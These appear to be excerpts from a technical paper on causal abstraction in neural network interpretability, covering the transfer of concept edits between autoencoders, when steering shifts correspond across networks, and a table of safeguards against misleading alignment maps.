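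Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with known factors. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, of which four reconstructed the data well enough to use. They changed one concept in the reference model by choosing the nearest activations with the desired value, then transferred the edit to those four with fitted maps between blocks. The normalised error was about 0.007 in the reference model and 0.009 to 0.012 after the transfer. The test was favourable because the data matched the autoencoders' structure.

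The theorem covers hard interventions on whole blocks but does not settle the soft case. For a steering shift in one network to correspond to a shift in another, the recoding between them must meet a stricter condition. Suppose one network stores a quantity as X and another stores it as X³. Fixing X at 2 corresponds to fixing the second value at 8. But adding 1 to X corresponds to adding 7 to the second value when X is 1 and adding 19 when X is 2, so no single shift matches. If the recoding instead multiplies by a matrix A and adds a constant, adding v in the first network always corresponds to adding Av in the second.

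### Which safeguard removes which failure

| Failure | Safeguard that removes it | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The state map does the computing | linear maps, with tests on new kinds of input | some networks store variables non-linearly |
| The map joins unrelated directions | interventions on the other coordinates, alone and in combination | researchers must know which coordinates to test |
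| The edit opens an unused route | comparison with natural activations that have the intended high-level values | such activations may not exist |
| Different vectors give the same output | a readout chosen in advance, and more kinds of intervention | untested interventions may still distinguish them |

These safeguards can't replace one another. Staying close to natural activations, for instance, doesn't rule out a lookup table, because the unused activations in the first example could be (0.01, 1) instead of (10, 1). Allowing more combinations doesn't rule one out either, because if the researcher copies both C and R, the network receives a complete natural activation and gives the right answer.

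Requiring natural activations can also rule out combinations of values that a test needs. For example, distinguishing "equals" from "and" in the multiplication model requires a combination that never occurs naturally. A partial solution is to allow new combinations but keep each component within its natural range. Giving a long text the component value 1 of a short one meets this requirement, but copying P in the adder does not, because it takes S to −3.5.
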